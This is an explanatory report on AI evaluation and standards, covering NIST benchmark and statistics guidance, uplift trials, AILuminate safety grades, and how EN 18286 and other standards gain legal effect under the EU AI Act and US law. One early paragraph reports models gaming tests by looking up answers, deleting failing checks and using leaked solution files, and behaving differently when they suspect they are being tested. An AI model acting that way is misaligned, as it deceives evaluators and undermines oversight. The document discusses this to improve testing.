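Both guides require testers to define the ability they want to measure before choosing a benchmark. "Good at chemistry" is too vague, but "answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in chemistry" is precise and makes it clear that the result will reveal little about laboratory work. Testers then read some of the questions and record whether the benchmark measures the ability directly or only something related to it. A benchmark is no use for comparing leading models if they all score 97% on it, and it can make a model look better than it is if its questions have leaked into the training data.

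Testers often have to adjust their instructions several times before a model shows what it can do. A model may fail questions it could solve because it gives its answers in the wrong format. But if testers keep adjusting the instructions on the same questions, the instructions may end up suiting only those questions. The network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for a first look, 70–80% for adjusting the setup, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

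Evaluators should score every model by the same rules, but they can give different models different instructions. They may use the instructions that suit each model best if they want to know the most it can do, but should use instructions like their customers' if they want to know what customers will experience.

Models have also taken shortcuts in tests, such as looking up benchmark answers online, removing the checks their code was failing and finding solution files left in the test environment. Kristen Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that NIST treats internet access as a particularly consequential choice for this reason. Cutting off access prevents some cheating but makes the test less realistic for a product that searches the web. A model may also behave differently when something in the question suggests that it is being tested. Testers can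 report when a model says it suspects this, but the network concedes that a model may notice the test without saying so.

Testers often use a second language model to judge answers to questions with no single right answer, and the network wants them to check a sample of that model's verdicts against human ones. They should keep full logs and record the version of the model being tested, its settings and the company that hosted it, since the same model can perform differently on different hosts. The report should state how uncertain the score is and claim no more than the benchmark can support.

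The network's guide leaves out red teaming, tests of AI agents, studies of how models tend to behave and the design of new evaluations. These subjects include much of what matters for severe risks, although the guide refers readers to other work on agents. The guide also doesn't specify which steps a testing firm should drop when it cannot afford them all, a choice small firms will face on almost every job.

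### What a score shows beyond the benchmark

NIST notes in a list of open research questions that some published benchmark results have no error bars. Error bars can also mislead if readers don't know which uncertainty they represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things a score can measure: benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions that the benchmark samples.

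Take an invented model that answers 200 questions five times each and gets 80% right on average. It finds some questions easier than others, and the variance of its success rate between questions is 0.12. Its answers to the same question also differ from run to run, with an average variance of 0.04. For accuracy on the fixed benchmark, only the variation between runs matters, because the questions would be the same if someone repeated the test. The standard error is:

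√(0.04 / 1,000) ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points

For accuracy on the wider set, the tester must also allow for the chance that these 200 questions were unusually easy or hard:

√(0.12 / 200 + 0.04 / 1,000) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points

Suppose a competing model with similar variances scores 83%. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error of the gap is √2 times that of one score, or 0.9 points on the benchmark and 3.6 points on the wider set. The 3-point lead is more than three standard errors on the benchmark, so the competitor is clearly better at these 200 questions. On the wider set, the lead is less than one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

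This is somewhat unfair to the competitor, because both models answered the same questions. If they struggle with the same ones, an unlucky selection lowers both scores, and its effect on the gap partly cancels out. The lead would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level if the correlation between the two models' success rates across questions were above about 0.87. Checking this requires each model's results on each question, not just the overall scores of 80% and 83%.

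Extra runs hardly help, because with only 200 questions the standard error on the wider set would be 2.4 points even with unlimited runs. If the errors were independent, the tester would need about 1,100 questions, with five runs each, to establish a 3-point lead. The network's advice on dividing the questions makes this harder. If a tester reserves a quarter of the 200 for the final score, that score is based on only 50 questions, and the standard error on the wider set doubles to about 5 points. However, the network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a benchmark with thousands of questions would not have this problem.

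Many testers divide the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. In the invented example, this gives a standard error of 2.5 points, which is right for the wider set of questions but four times too large for the fixed benchmark. Treating all 1,000 answers as independent would give 1.3 points, which is wrong for both.

Keller and colleagues also tried a generalised linear mixed model, a more elaborate method that estimates language models' abilities and the questions' difficulty together. They applied it to results from 22 models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary from February 2026, the method often gave more precise estimates than the usual ones, though it relies on more assumptions. It also revealed problems that average scores don't show. On one set of science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels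 were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. In another benchmark, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on logic problems, but they answered each logic problem less consistently than each table problem.

All these calculations treat the benchmark as a random sample of some wider set of questions. Benchmark writers seldom choose questions at random, so the true uncertainty is usually larger. The wider set also consists only of similar questions, so even a precise score on medical exam questions does not show how a model will advise a frightened patient.

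### Tests built around an organisation or its users

*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2), which NIST released as a draft in August 2026, describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. It is intended for organisations whose needs no existing benchmark meets. "TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The organisation puts the AI system through "events" and uses "tools" to collect data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts it wants to measure.

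As an event, a firm that sells hiring software might ask 30 recruiters to choose interviewees with and without the software's ranking. Software that records their choices would be a tool, and one block could be how often recruiters follow a ranking that the firm has deliberately made wrong. No public benchmark would measure this, because it depends on the recruiters as much as on the model.

ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts the approach with "one-size-fits-all tests". But two firms with competing products could each design a sensible assessment and publish results that customers cannot compare. A firm could also leave out the event most likely to make its product look bad.

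NIST's November 2026 draft on uplift, SP 2400-801, addresses how much AI helps someone do a task. A benchmark can show that a model can describe the steps for growing a virus, but not whether an untrained person could follow them. To find out, researchers usually run a randomised trial. They assign people at random to work with an AI model or with ordinary resources such as internet search, then compare how many in each group succeed.

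Such trials need a lot of people. Suppose 100 people work with the model and 100 without it, and 30% of the first group complete the task against 20% of the second. The 95% confidence interval for the 10-point difference runs from about −2 to +22 points, so the model may have made no difference, or it may have more than doubled the success rate. Enlarging the trial requires recruiting more people, which takes longer than rerunning a benchmark.

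Researchers are still working out how to run these trials well. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* and found methodological problems at every stage. The remedies they describe include shared libraries of tasks and test setups with version numbers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) borrows from fields with a longer tradition of trials. It starts with four established kinds of validity, which cover questions such as whether the AI caused the difference and whether the result would hold for other people, and adds a principle on transparency and repeatability. Better methods would narrow the interval in the example, but someone would still have to decide whether an uplift of 10 points is too dangerous.

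Tests before release cannot cover everything that users will do. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published as NIST AI 800-4, studied how organisations monitor systems in use. They drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025, and sorted monitoring into six categories:

- whether the system still works as intended
- whether its service stays consistent
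- how people experience it
- its security
- its compliance with rules
- its large-scale effects

The report surveys unsolved problems and does not give instructions. Rao and colleagues call best practices "nascent" and list questions as basic as who should monitor a system and how often. Practitioners at the workshops repeatedly asked for more guidance on field studies and on tracking incidents.

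### AILuminate

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, comes closer than any of these documents to defining a good result. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, tests how a chatbot responds to prompts that invite harmful answers. The prompts cover 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, suicide and self-harm, hate, privacy, and specialist advice such as medical or legal. An assessment standard defines which answers count as violations in each category.

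MLCommons keeps about 12,000 of its English prompts hidden and gives developers a separate set for practice, so they cannot train their systems on the exact prompts in the official test. A group of specialised language models judges the answers, because people could not read so many for every system. MLCommons then compares the share of violating answers with that of a reference built from small, openly available models. The last column below shows what the grades would mean if the reference gave violating answers to 4% of prompts, a figure invented for illustration.

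| Grade | Share of violating answers | With a reference of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference's share | 0.1% to 2% |
| Good | From half to 1.5 times the reference's share | 2% to 6% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference's share | 6% to 12% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference's share | Above 12% |

Only the top grade has a fixed limit. In the example, a system could give 600 violating answers to 12,000 prompts and still be graded Good, because the grade means only that the system is about as safe as the reference. If MLCommons later chose a safer reference, an unchanged system could drop to Fair. Relative grades do let MLCommons raise its demands as the technology improves.

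The fixed limit for Excellent requires a very accurate automated judge. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers, a perfectly safe system would appear to have ten times as many violations as the limit allows. MLCommons acknowledges that its judge makes errors and that single prompts are a limited test. Someone who wants dangerous information may get it over a long conversation in which no single message looks alarming.

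No system received Excellent in the first results. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet received Very Good, and OpenAI's GPT-4o received Good. Both companies have since replaced those models several times, so the grades are of little use to anyone choosing a chatbot in December 2026.

NIST also uses hidden questions. Its AI Technology Evaluation programme, launched in July 2026, grades models on data exclusive to it (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the programme is starting with models that process images as well as text. Secrecy protects a test from leaks, but it prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the questions or answer key, so they have to trust whoever wrote the test.

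### Reliability and the average score

Four researchers at Princeton University argue in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that NIST's draft on benchmarks focuses too much on accuracy. They report testing 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. They gave AI agents each task five times, and also varied the wording of instructions, the format of data and the faults in the surrounding software. Their twelve measures cover consistency, robustness to such changes, how well agents predict their own failures, and how severe the harm is when they fail.

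Two agents that both complete 70% of their tasks can differ in consistency, and a report that gives only the average doesn't show the difference. One agent might always succeed at the same seven tasks out of ten and always fail at the other three, so its owner can give those three to a person. The other might have a 70% chance of success at every task. It would then have only a 17% chance of completing a given task five times in a row, and its owner couldn't know which attempts to check.

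The study found that accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often coped well with a software fault but failed when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Most could not tell which tasks they would get wrong. The study describes its findings as preliminary and used only a few benchmarks. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the gap between accuracy and reliability may have changed, but the argument for measuring reliability separately does not depend on the size of that gap.

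The study's results also show how much a test depends on its answer key. One customer-service benchmark contained grading errors, so it marked some agents as overconfident when they had solved the task. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, almost all of the agents' scores for predicting their own failures improved.

The Princeton University researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to recommend reporting the worst outcomes as well as the average. They also suggest releasing transcripts, the full records of what an agent did. In the customer-service tests, transcripts showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, which could not be seen from a final score. NIST's draft already mentions repeated runs, worst-case behaviour and transcripts, so the dispute is mostly about how much weight to give them. Most organisations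 could afford five runs of a short benchmark, but the cost of repeating long agent tasks could be a serious obstacle.

In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, also welcomes the draft but urges NIST to expand it, because evaluation standards determine what gets measured.

### Who decides what is good enough

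As with the process standards, a developer could follow all of this guidance and still release a system that often fails.

| Document | What it gives a tester | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Software-testing methods for AI systems | None |
| NIST AI 800-2, draft | Practices for benchmark tests | None |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Statistical methods | None |
| NIST AI 800-4 | Categories and open problems in monitoring | None |
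| NIST AI 200-2, draft | A method for designing an assessment | None; the organisation sets its own objectives |
| The international network's guide | Steps for running existing evaluations | None; interpreting results is out of scope |
| AILuminate | Prompts, automated judging and five grades | Limits for each grade, but no grade that a system must reach |

No single pass mark would suit every use. The Princeton researchers observe that 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant whose work a person checks but too low for a system that acts alone. Aviation deals with this problem by setting reliability targets according to the consequences of each failure, and the researchers suggest something similar for AI.

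The aviation model is hard to copy because ruling out rare failures takes many tests. Suppose a standard allowed an agent to take a destructive action, such as deleting a customer's database, in no more than one task in 10,000. A tester would need about 30,000 independent tasks without any such action to be 95% confident that the agent met the limit. Even then, the result would hold only for tasks like those in the test. For common, less serious failures, such as a wrong refund, a few hundred tasks could be enough, and a committee could reasonably start with those failures.

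A standard that sets a pass mark also has to specify how to treat uncertainty. If the pass mark is 80% and a model scores 80% with a standard error of 2.5 points, there is roughly an even chance that its accuracy on the wider set of questions is below 80%. The standard could instead require the tester to be 95% confident that the model's accuracy exceeds 80%, which would require a score of about 84%. Companies would then have a reason to use more questions, because a smaller standard error would lower the score needed to pass.

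Organisations can set limits for particular uses without waiting for a committee. A bank, for example, could refuse to buy any chatbot with an AILuminate grade below Very Good. A testing standard could also require developers to write down, before a test, which result would stop a release. The network already recommends preregistration, which means agreeing on a test's aims and methods before collecting any data. Adding the limit to that record would stop a developer from choosing one after seeing the score, though it would not guarantee that the limit is sensible.

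## How a voluntary standard gains legal effect in the European Union

EN 18286 gained legal effect in October 2026, when the European Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal. The citation gives companies that follow the standard a presumption of conformity, which makes it harder for authorities to prove a breach. Companies can still comply with the law in other ways.

### From the law to the Official Journal

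The process starts with a law's essential requirements, which define the results a product must achieve but leave the technical means open. Article 15 of the AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. It does not specify how to measure accuracy or what level is appropriate for software that ranks job applicants. The EU has written many of its product laws this way since 1985, because legislators had found it slow to agree on technical details for each product.

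The Commission then sends the standards bodies a request listing the requirements it wants standards for. The bodies can decline, but CEN and CENELEC accepted the request for the AI Act. The revised version, the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act main document and annexes*, states that cited standards will give a presumption of conformity with Articles 9 to 15, which run from risk management to cybersecurity.

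Each standard meant for citation has an annex, called Annex ZA in European standards, that matches its clauses to articles of the law. When a standard is finished, the European Commission checks it against the law. If it passes, the Commission adopts a decision to publish the standard's reference, which is its number and title without the text. For EN 18286 this was Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which Digital Policy Alert lists as the legal basis for the standard's effect from 14 October 2026. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, or cite it with a restriction that excludes part of the text.

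### What the presumption changes

Suppose an authority doubts that the 60-employee company selling applicant-ranking software has a proper quality management system. If the company designed the system itself, it must show how the system meets each element of Article 17, but if it followed EN 18286, the authority must show that the system does not comply. The European Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities, which must "disprove conformity".

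An authority could do so by showing that the company did not follow the standard, for instance because it released a version without the tests that its own procedures require. It could also try to show that the company followed EN 18286 and still fell short of the Act, since the presumption is rebuttable. That would be much harder, because the authority would have to argue that a text the Commission had reviewed and approved was not good enough in this case.

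The company still has to keep evidence that it follows the standard. It does not need a certificate to benefit from the presumption, though one might help persuade an inspector.

The presumption does not show that the software is fair to applicants, and it does not protect the company under other laws. The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), warns that other EU legislation may apply to the same product and that the presumption lasts only while the standard's reference stays on the Official Journal's list. A company that relies on EN 18286 therefore has to keep checking the list.

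The presumption has little practical use for now because authorities cannot yet enforce the duty it relates to. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an EU regulation, postponed Article 17 along with the high-risk rules. A provider who adopts EN 18286 today is preparing for a duty that will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

The Act's wording also leaves some doubt about how far the presumption reaches. According to *Article 40* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, high-risk systems that conform to cited standards are presumed to meet the requirements in "Section 2" of the chapter on high-risk AI. The duty to have a quality management system is in Section 3. Read literally, the rule would give EN 18286 legal effect for technical documentation, which is in Section 2, but not for quality management, its main subject.

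The Commission evidently reads the rule more broadly, or it would have had little reason to request and cite the standard. The Omnibus also supports the broader reading, because it added a passage to Article 40 that mentions a presumption of conformity with the requirements or obligations in both sections. A court would probably accept this reading, but legislators could have removed the doubt by also amending the first paragraph.

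### What Annex ZA covers

Annex ZA of EN 18286 covers only parts of Articles 17 and 11. The October 2025 enquiry draft shows how the annex's table works, although the final version differs.

| Provision of the AI Act | Treatment in the enquiry draft |
|---|---|
| Article 11(1), first sentence: technical documentation | Covered by one clause |
| Article 17(1): the elements of a quality management system | Covered, with a condition for risk management |
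| Article 17(2): adapting the system to the provider's size | Not covered |
| Article 72: monitoring after sale | Covered by one clause |
| Articles 9, 10 and 12 to 15: risk, data, logging, transparency, oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Not listed |

Article 17 requires a quality management system to include the risk management system described in Article 9. In the draft, CEN-CENELEC made the presumption of conformity for this element "subject to use of a risk management system compliant with Article 9". No standard has been cited for Article 9, so a provider would have to prove for itself that it met this condition. An authority could dispute this element even if it accepted the rest of the quality system.

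The gap on Article 17(2) affects small companies. That paragraph lets a provider scale its quality system to its size, as long as it keeps the rigour needed to make its AI systems comply. A small company that did less than EN 18286 requires could still argue that its system was proportionate, but it could not rely on a presumption of conformity.

The Omnibus gives such companies another option. Small and medium-sized enterprises with no partner or linked enterprises can now meet certain elements of Article 17 in a simplified way, which previously only microenterprises could do. The Commission still has to explain in guidelines which elements qualify. The hiring company might save money by waiting for those guidelines, but it would be in a weaker position in a dispute.

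### A seller of applicant-ranking software

The hiring company can rely on EN 18286 for quality management. For most of the other requirements it has to choose its own solutions and document them, because by late October 2026 the Commission had cited no other standard for the Act.

| Requirement | What the company does without a cited standard |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Explains how it identified risks to applicants and why it accepts those that remain |
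| Data (Article 10) | Records where the old applications came from and how it checked them for bias |
| Logging (Article 12) | Decides which events the software records |
| Information and oversight (Articles 13 and 14) | Writes instructions for recruiters and lets them override a ranking |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Chooses tests and limits, and justifies both |

If an authority questioned the four-point gap between men and women in the company's test, the company might argue that it had looked for the causes, corrected what it could, and told employers about the rest. EN 18286 would help the company show that it had followed an orderly procedure, but the company would have to persuade the authority by other means that a gap of four percentage points is acceptable.

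The company can use drafts and international standards to support its case. For example, following the draft on risk management would suggest that it took the problem seriously. A regulator might find this convincing, but no rule requires it to.

For cybersecurity, the company may not need the missing standard. The Omnibus repeats in the AI Act a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act that a high-risk system covered by both laws counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act. This would help only if the Cyber Resilience Act covered the company's software, and the company would still have to deal with accuracy and robustness separately.

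Providers of hiring software check their own compliance, without an outside assessor, whether or not they use harmonised standards. Under this procedure, called internal control, the company verifies its quality system, examines its technical documentation and signs a declaration that the software conforms to the Act. If its reasoning about the four-point gap is poor, the software can go on sale without anyone outside the company noticing.

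### A seller of remote biometric identification

Suppose a company sells face-recognition software to football grounds to spot banned spectators in a crowd. This is remote biometric identification, which belongs to the only category of sensitive uses for which the Act can require an outside assessment before sale. A notified body, which is an organisation that a national authority has designated for the task, carries out the assessment and examines both the quality management system and the technical documentation.

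Under the European Union's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* (2024), a biometric provider that has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications where applicable, can choose between internal control and a notified body. *Article 43 conformity assessment* lists the situations in which the choice disappears:

- there are no harmonised standards and no common specifications
- the provider has applied a harmonised standard only in part, or not at all
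- common specifications exist but the provider has not applied them
- the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, in which case the outside assessment concerns only the restricted part

Following EN 18286 is not enough to let the face-recognition company assess itself. To have that option, it must use cited standards to show compliance with the requirements in Section 2, and most of those requirements have no cited standard yet. If the rules applied today, the company would need a notified body. If the Commission cites the missing standards before December 2027 and the company applies all of them in full, it can assess itself.

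The company may choose any notified body if it sells to football grounds. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

The standards are therefore voluntary for this company, but not following them is expensive. A company that uses its own method, even a better one, has to pay an outside assessor and wait for the assessment, while a competitor that applies the standards in full avoids both.

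The arrangement makes sense if the standards are specific enough to replace the assessor's judgement, but it looks riskier if they mostly tell a provider to set its own limits. Suppose the future standard on accuracy required the company to choose and justify a maximum rate of false matches. The company could choose a lenient rate, justify it in writing and approve its own work, without an independent check of a system that scans thousands of faces. An authority could investigate later, but by then the stewards might have turned away many innocent spectators.

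A similar rule applies to some products that already fall under EU safety laws. Some of these laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have followed harmonised standards. When a product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Section 2. A single missing standard can therefore rule out self-assessment, unless common specifications cover the same requirements.

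### Penalties

Authorities can fine a provider for breaching the AI Act, but not merely for ignoring EN 18286. *Article 99* (2024) sets the maximum fine for breaching a provider's obligations for high-risk systems at €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower of the two.

The Omnibus extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps", companies somewhat too large to count as medium-sized. This can make a large difference, as hypothetical turnovers show.

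| Provider | Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hiring company | €10 million | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| A small mid-cap | €100 million | €3 million | €3 million; €15 million before the Omnibus |
| A large company | €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |

The fine alone may not persuade the hiring company to fix its four-point gap. The company had estimated its expected loss from discrimination cases at €20,000 a year and the cost of retraining the model at €150,000. A 5% annual chance of the maximum fine adds €15,000 to the expected loss, so retraining still looks expensive over a few years. The authorities' power to take the software off the market is a stronger threat, because the company could lose most of its income.

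The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole charge of many systems whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model. If a developer of a large language model sold its own hiring tool based on that model, the AI Office rather than a national authority would supervise the tool. The office can inspect premises, order access to a system and impose fines. To force a provider to cooperate or obey a decision, it can also demand payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

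### When a standard is late or flawed

Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do not meet the request or do not adequately address fundamental rights. It can do this only if no standard for the requirements in question has been cited and none is expected to be within a reasonable period.

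In the version of the AI Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission must consult an advisory forum and inform a committee of the member states before it prepares common specifications. National representatives then vote on them. Following common specifications brings the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard. A provider may use another solution but must justify that it is at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

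CEN and CENELEC have missed several deadlines, so the Commission could reasonably justify using this power. But in July 2026 the Omnibus listed common specifications among the supporting documents that were also late. To write them, the Commission would need people who know how to test a dataset or measure robustness, many of whom already sit on JTC 21, and it would face the same lack of agreed methods. It could settle disputes faster, though, because it would not need consensus among hundreds of experts.

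A standard can also be delivered on time but be inadequate. Under the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation, a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection if it believes that a harmonised standard does not fully satisfy the requirements it is meant to cover. The Commission consults the member states' committee and then decides whether to cite the standard, cite it with restrictions or refuse to cite it. If the standard is already cited, the Commission can keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

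If Spain found that a clause of EN 18286 let providers wait too long before investigating complaints, it could ask the Commission to exclude that clause. If the Commission agreed, providers could still follow the clause but would no longer be presumed to comply with the law on that point. A consumer group with the same objection has no such right and would first have to persuade a government or the Parliament.

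### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Omnibus moved the duties for high-risk systems with sensitive uses, such as hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, it moved them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union's main reasons, given in the preamble, were that the standards and other guidance were late and that the national authorities responsible for enforcement were late too. It believed that keeping the old dates risked a significant and unjustified increase in costs.

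The new passage in Article 40 requires the Commission to ask the standards bodies, "without undue delay", for documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and product safety laws at the same time. A maker of medical devices that use AI could then avoid repeating similar tests and paperwork. According to the preamble, these documents should build on standards cited under the AI Act, but most of those standards do not exist yet. The amendment sets no deadline for completing the documents.

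The delay arguably put things in a sensible order. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the aim was partly to give companies the standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect. Danish Standards runs JTC 21's secretariat and so has an interest in this explanation, but the argument is good. Without standards, the hiring company would have to guess what testing an authority would accept, and might rebuild its process a year later when the standard came out. A large competitor could more easily afford lawyers to help it guess. The rules would also have protected few applicants, because nobody was ready to enforce them.

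The opposite view is that private standards committees delayed public law. In 2024, Parliament and the member states agreed on a date, but the committees, which they did not control, failed to finish in time. Some of the people writing the standards worked for companies that wanted the rules to apply later, so the industry had little reason to hurry, even if nobody stalled on purpose.

The breadth of the delay supports the critics' case. The Omnibus postponed nearly all of the chapter's first three sections, including duties that require no technical standard. Article 26, for example, requires employers who use high-risk software in decisions about people to tell those people about it. An employer could do so by adding a sentence to a job advertisement, without waiting for JTC 21 to finish a standard. The Omnibus also postponed the requirement that certain public bodies and companies assess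 a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

Legislators can also impose a duty without a standard, as they did in the same regulation. They banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the system has another purpose and "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against such images. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, less than five months after the regulation was adopted, whether or not a harmonised standard has specified which safeguards are adequate. This is a narrower problem than the accuracy of every high-risk system, so the comparison is limited.

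The delay will also have effects after 2027, because a high-risk system that first goes on sale before the new date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly. If the hiring company launches its software in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to new customers for years. Software that changes often will lose this exemption sooner. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

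The fixed dates that Parliament and the member states adopted in the final law limit the influence of the standards bodies. Under the Commission's proposal of November 2025, the duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than the present dates. If JTC 21 is late again, the duties will still begin in December 2027 unless legislators vote for another delay. Postponing the technical requirements was defensible, but the stated reason does not justify postponing the rest.

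### Harmonised standards in court

In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether a text written by a private body can be part of EU law. The builder of a youth centre in Dublin had bought crushed stone that contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and cracks appeared in the floors and ceilings. The builder repaired the centre and sued the supplier. The case depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret it.

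The Court's task is to interpret EU law, so it first had to establish that it could answer. It held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Official Journal has published its reference, even if companies can prove compliance in other ways. A private organisation had written the text, but the Commission had requested it and supervised the process, and the standard had legal effects only because of publication. By the same reasoning, a national court that is unsure what a clause of EN 18286 means can now ask the Court of Justice.

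The judgment also limited what a presumption can do. The builder sued under Irish contract law, which required goods to be of merchantable quality. The Court held that the presumption attached to the European standard did not bind the Irish court on that question. The same principle would probably help an employer who sued the hiring company over defective software. The company could cite EN 18286 as evidence of careful work, but the court would still decide the contract claim under national law.

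If standards are part of the law, people have a strong claim to read them for free, but standards bodies normally sell them and use the income to fund their work. In 2018 two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on the release of nickel. The Commission refused, to protect commercial interests, including copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

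The Court of Justice overturned that decision in March 2024. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to find out what the law requires and check whether products meet it. The Court did not decide whether copyright can protect harmonised standards, and it did not order CEN or its members to put them online for free. The case concerned documents that the Commission holds, so in practice people can ask the Commission for a copy. A rejected job applicant could use this route to read EN 18286.

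In *James Elliott*, the Court treated the standard as EU law partly because the Commission manages and monitors the process. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission stressed that the standards bodies are responsible for the technical content. These positions are somewhat in tension, though both can be true because the Commission reviews a standard before citing it. But when the Act uses a term as open as "appropriate" accuracy, the technical content may determine most of what the law means in practice.

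## How standards become binding in the United States, China and world trade law

The United States has no general counterpart to the EU's presumption of conformity. Ignoring NIST's AI Risk Management Framework does not in itself break federal law, and following it gives a company no automatic protection. A voluntary document becomes binding only when a rule, state law or contract adopts it, though courts can treat it as evidence of how a careful company behaves.

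### Federal rules and old editions

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies instead of writing their own. An agency can decline to use a standard that would conflict with other law or be impractical, but it must explain why to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, describes a voluntary consensus body as one with openness, balanced interests, due process, an appeals procedure and consensus. The Frontier Model Forum does not qualify because its members decide who may join. NIST does not qualify either when it writes guidance, because it settles the text itself. Agencies may still use such documents, but the Act does not require agencies to prefer them.

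The preference affects which standard an agency picks once it has decided to regulate. It does not oblige any agency to regulate AI.

An agency that wants to make a standard compulsory usually incorporates it by reference. The rule names the standard, and everyone subject to the rule must follow it as if its full text were printed there. The Office of the Federal Register must approve the incorporation, and its approval covers only one edition. If a rule named the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO published a new one in 2028, companies would still have to follow the 2023 text until the agency amended its rule, normally after public comment.

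Agencies can take decades to update the standards cited in their rules. In 2022 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed updating a forklift rule that still referred to a standard from 1969. An old forklift standard probably still prevents some accidents, but a rule that named a 2024 set of test questions for chatbots would have lost most of its value by now, since many models would answer nearly all of them correctly.

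In 2008, Congress made a private toy safety standard, ASTM F963, mandatory. The requirement stays current because new editions take effect 180 days after the standards body reports them, unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission objects. The same arrangement could keep an AI testing standard up to date, but it would let a private committee change the law whenever the regulator did not object. It would be safe only if the regulator had enough experts to read each revision and object in time.

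US medical device regulation comes closest to the European system. The Food and Drug Administration can recognise a standard, and a manufacturer can then declare that its device conforms to it instead of proving the same point itself. This route is open to a maker of software that reads X-rays, but not to the 60-employee hiring company from earlier sections.

Public access to these texts has caused disputes in the United States as well as in Europe. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that the nonprofit Public.Resource.Org could post standards online, free and noncommercially, once a law had incorporated them. The same nonprofit later won access to the EU's toy standards.

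### The state laws

Four states have tried different ways of connecting AI law to standards.

| State law | Role of standards | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large developers must publish how they incorporate standards | In force since January 2026 |
| Texas, HB 149 | Following NIST's guidance can support a defence | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado, SB 24-205 | Companies using high-risk AI would have needed a risk programme, judged partly against NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 | Delayed, then replaced before it took effect |
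| New York, RAISE Act | Duties similar to California's after amendment | Takes effect in January 2027 |

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework and describe in it how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law names no standard and does not require developers to adopt one, so a developer could explain that it had looked at NIST's guidance and preferred its own methods.

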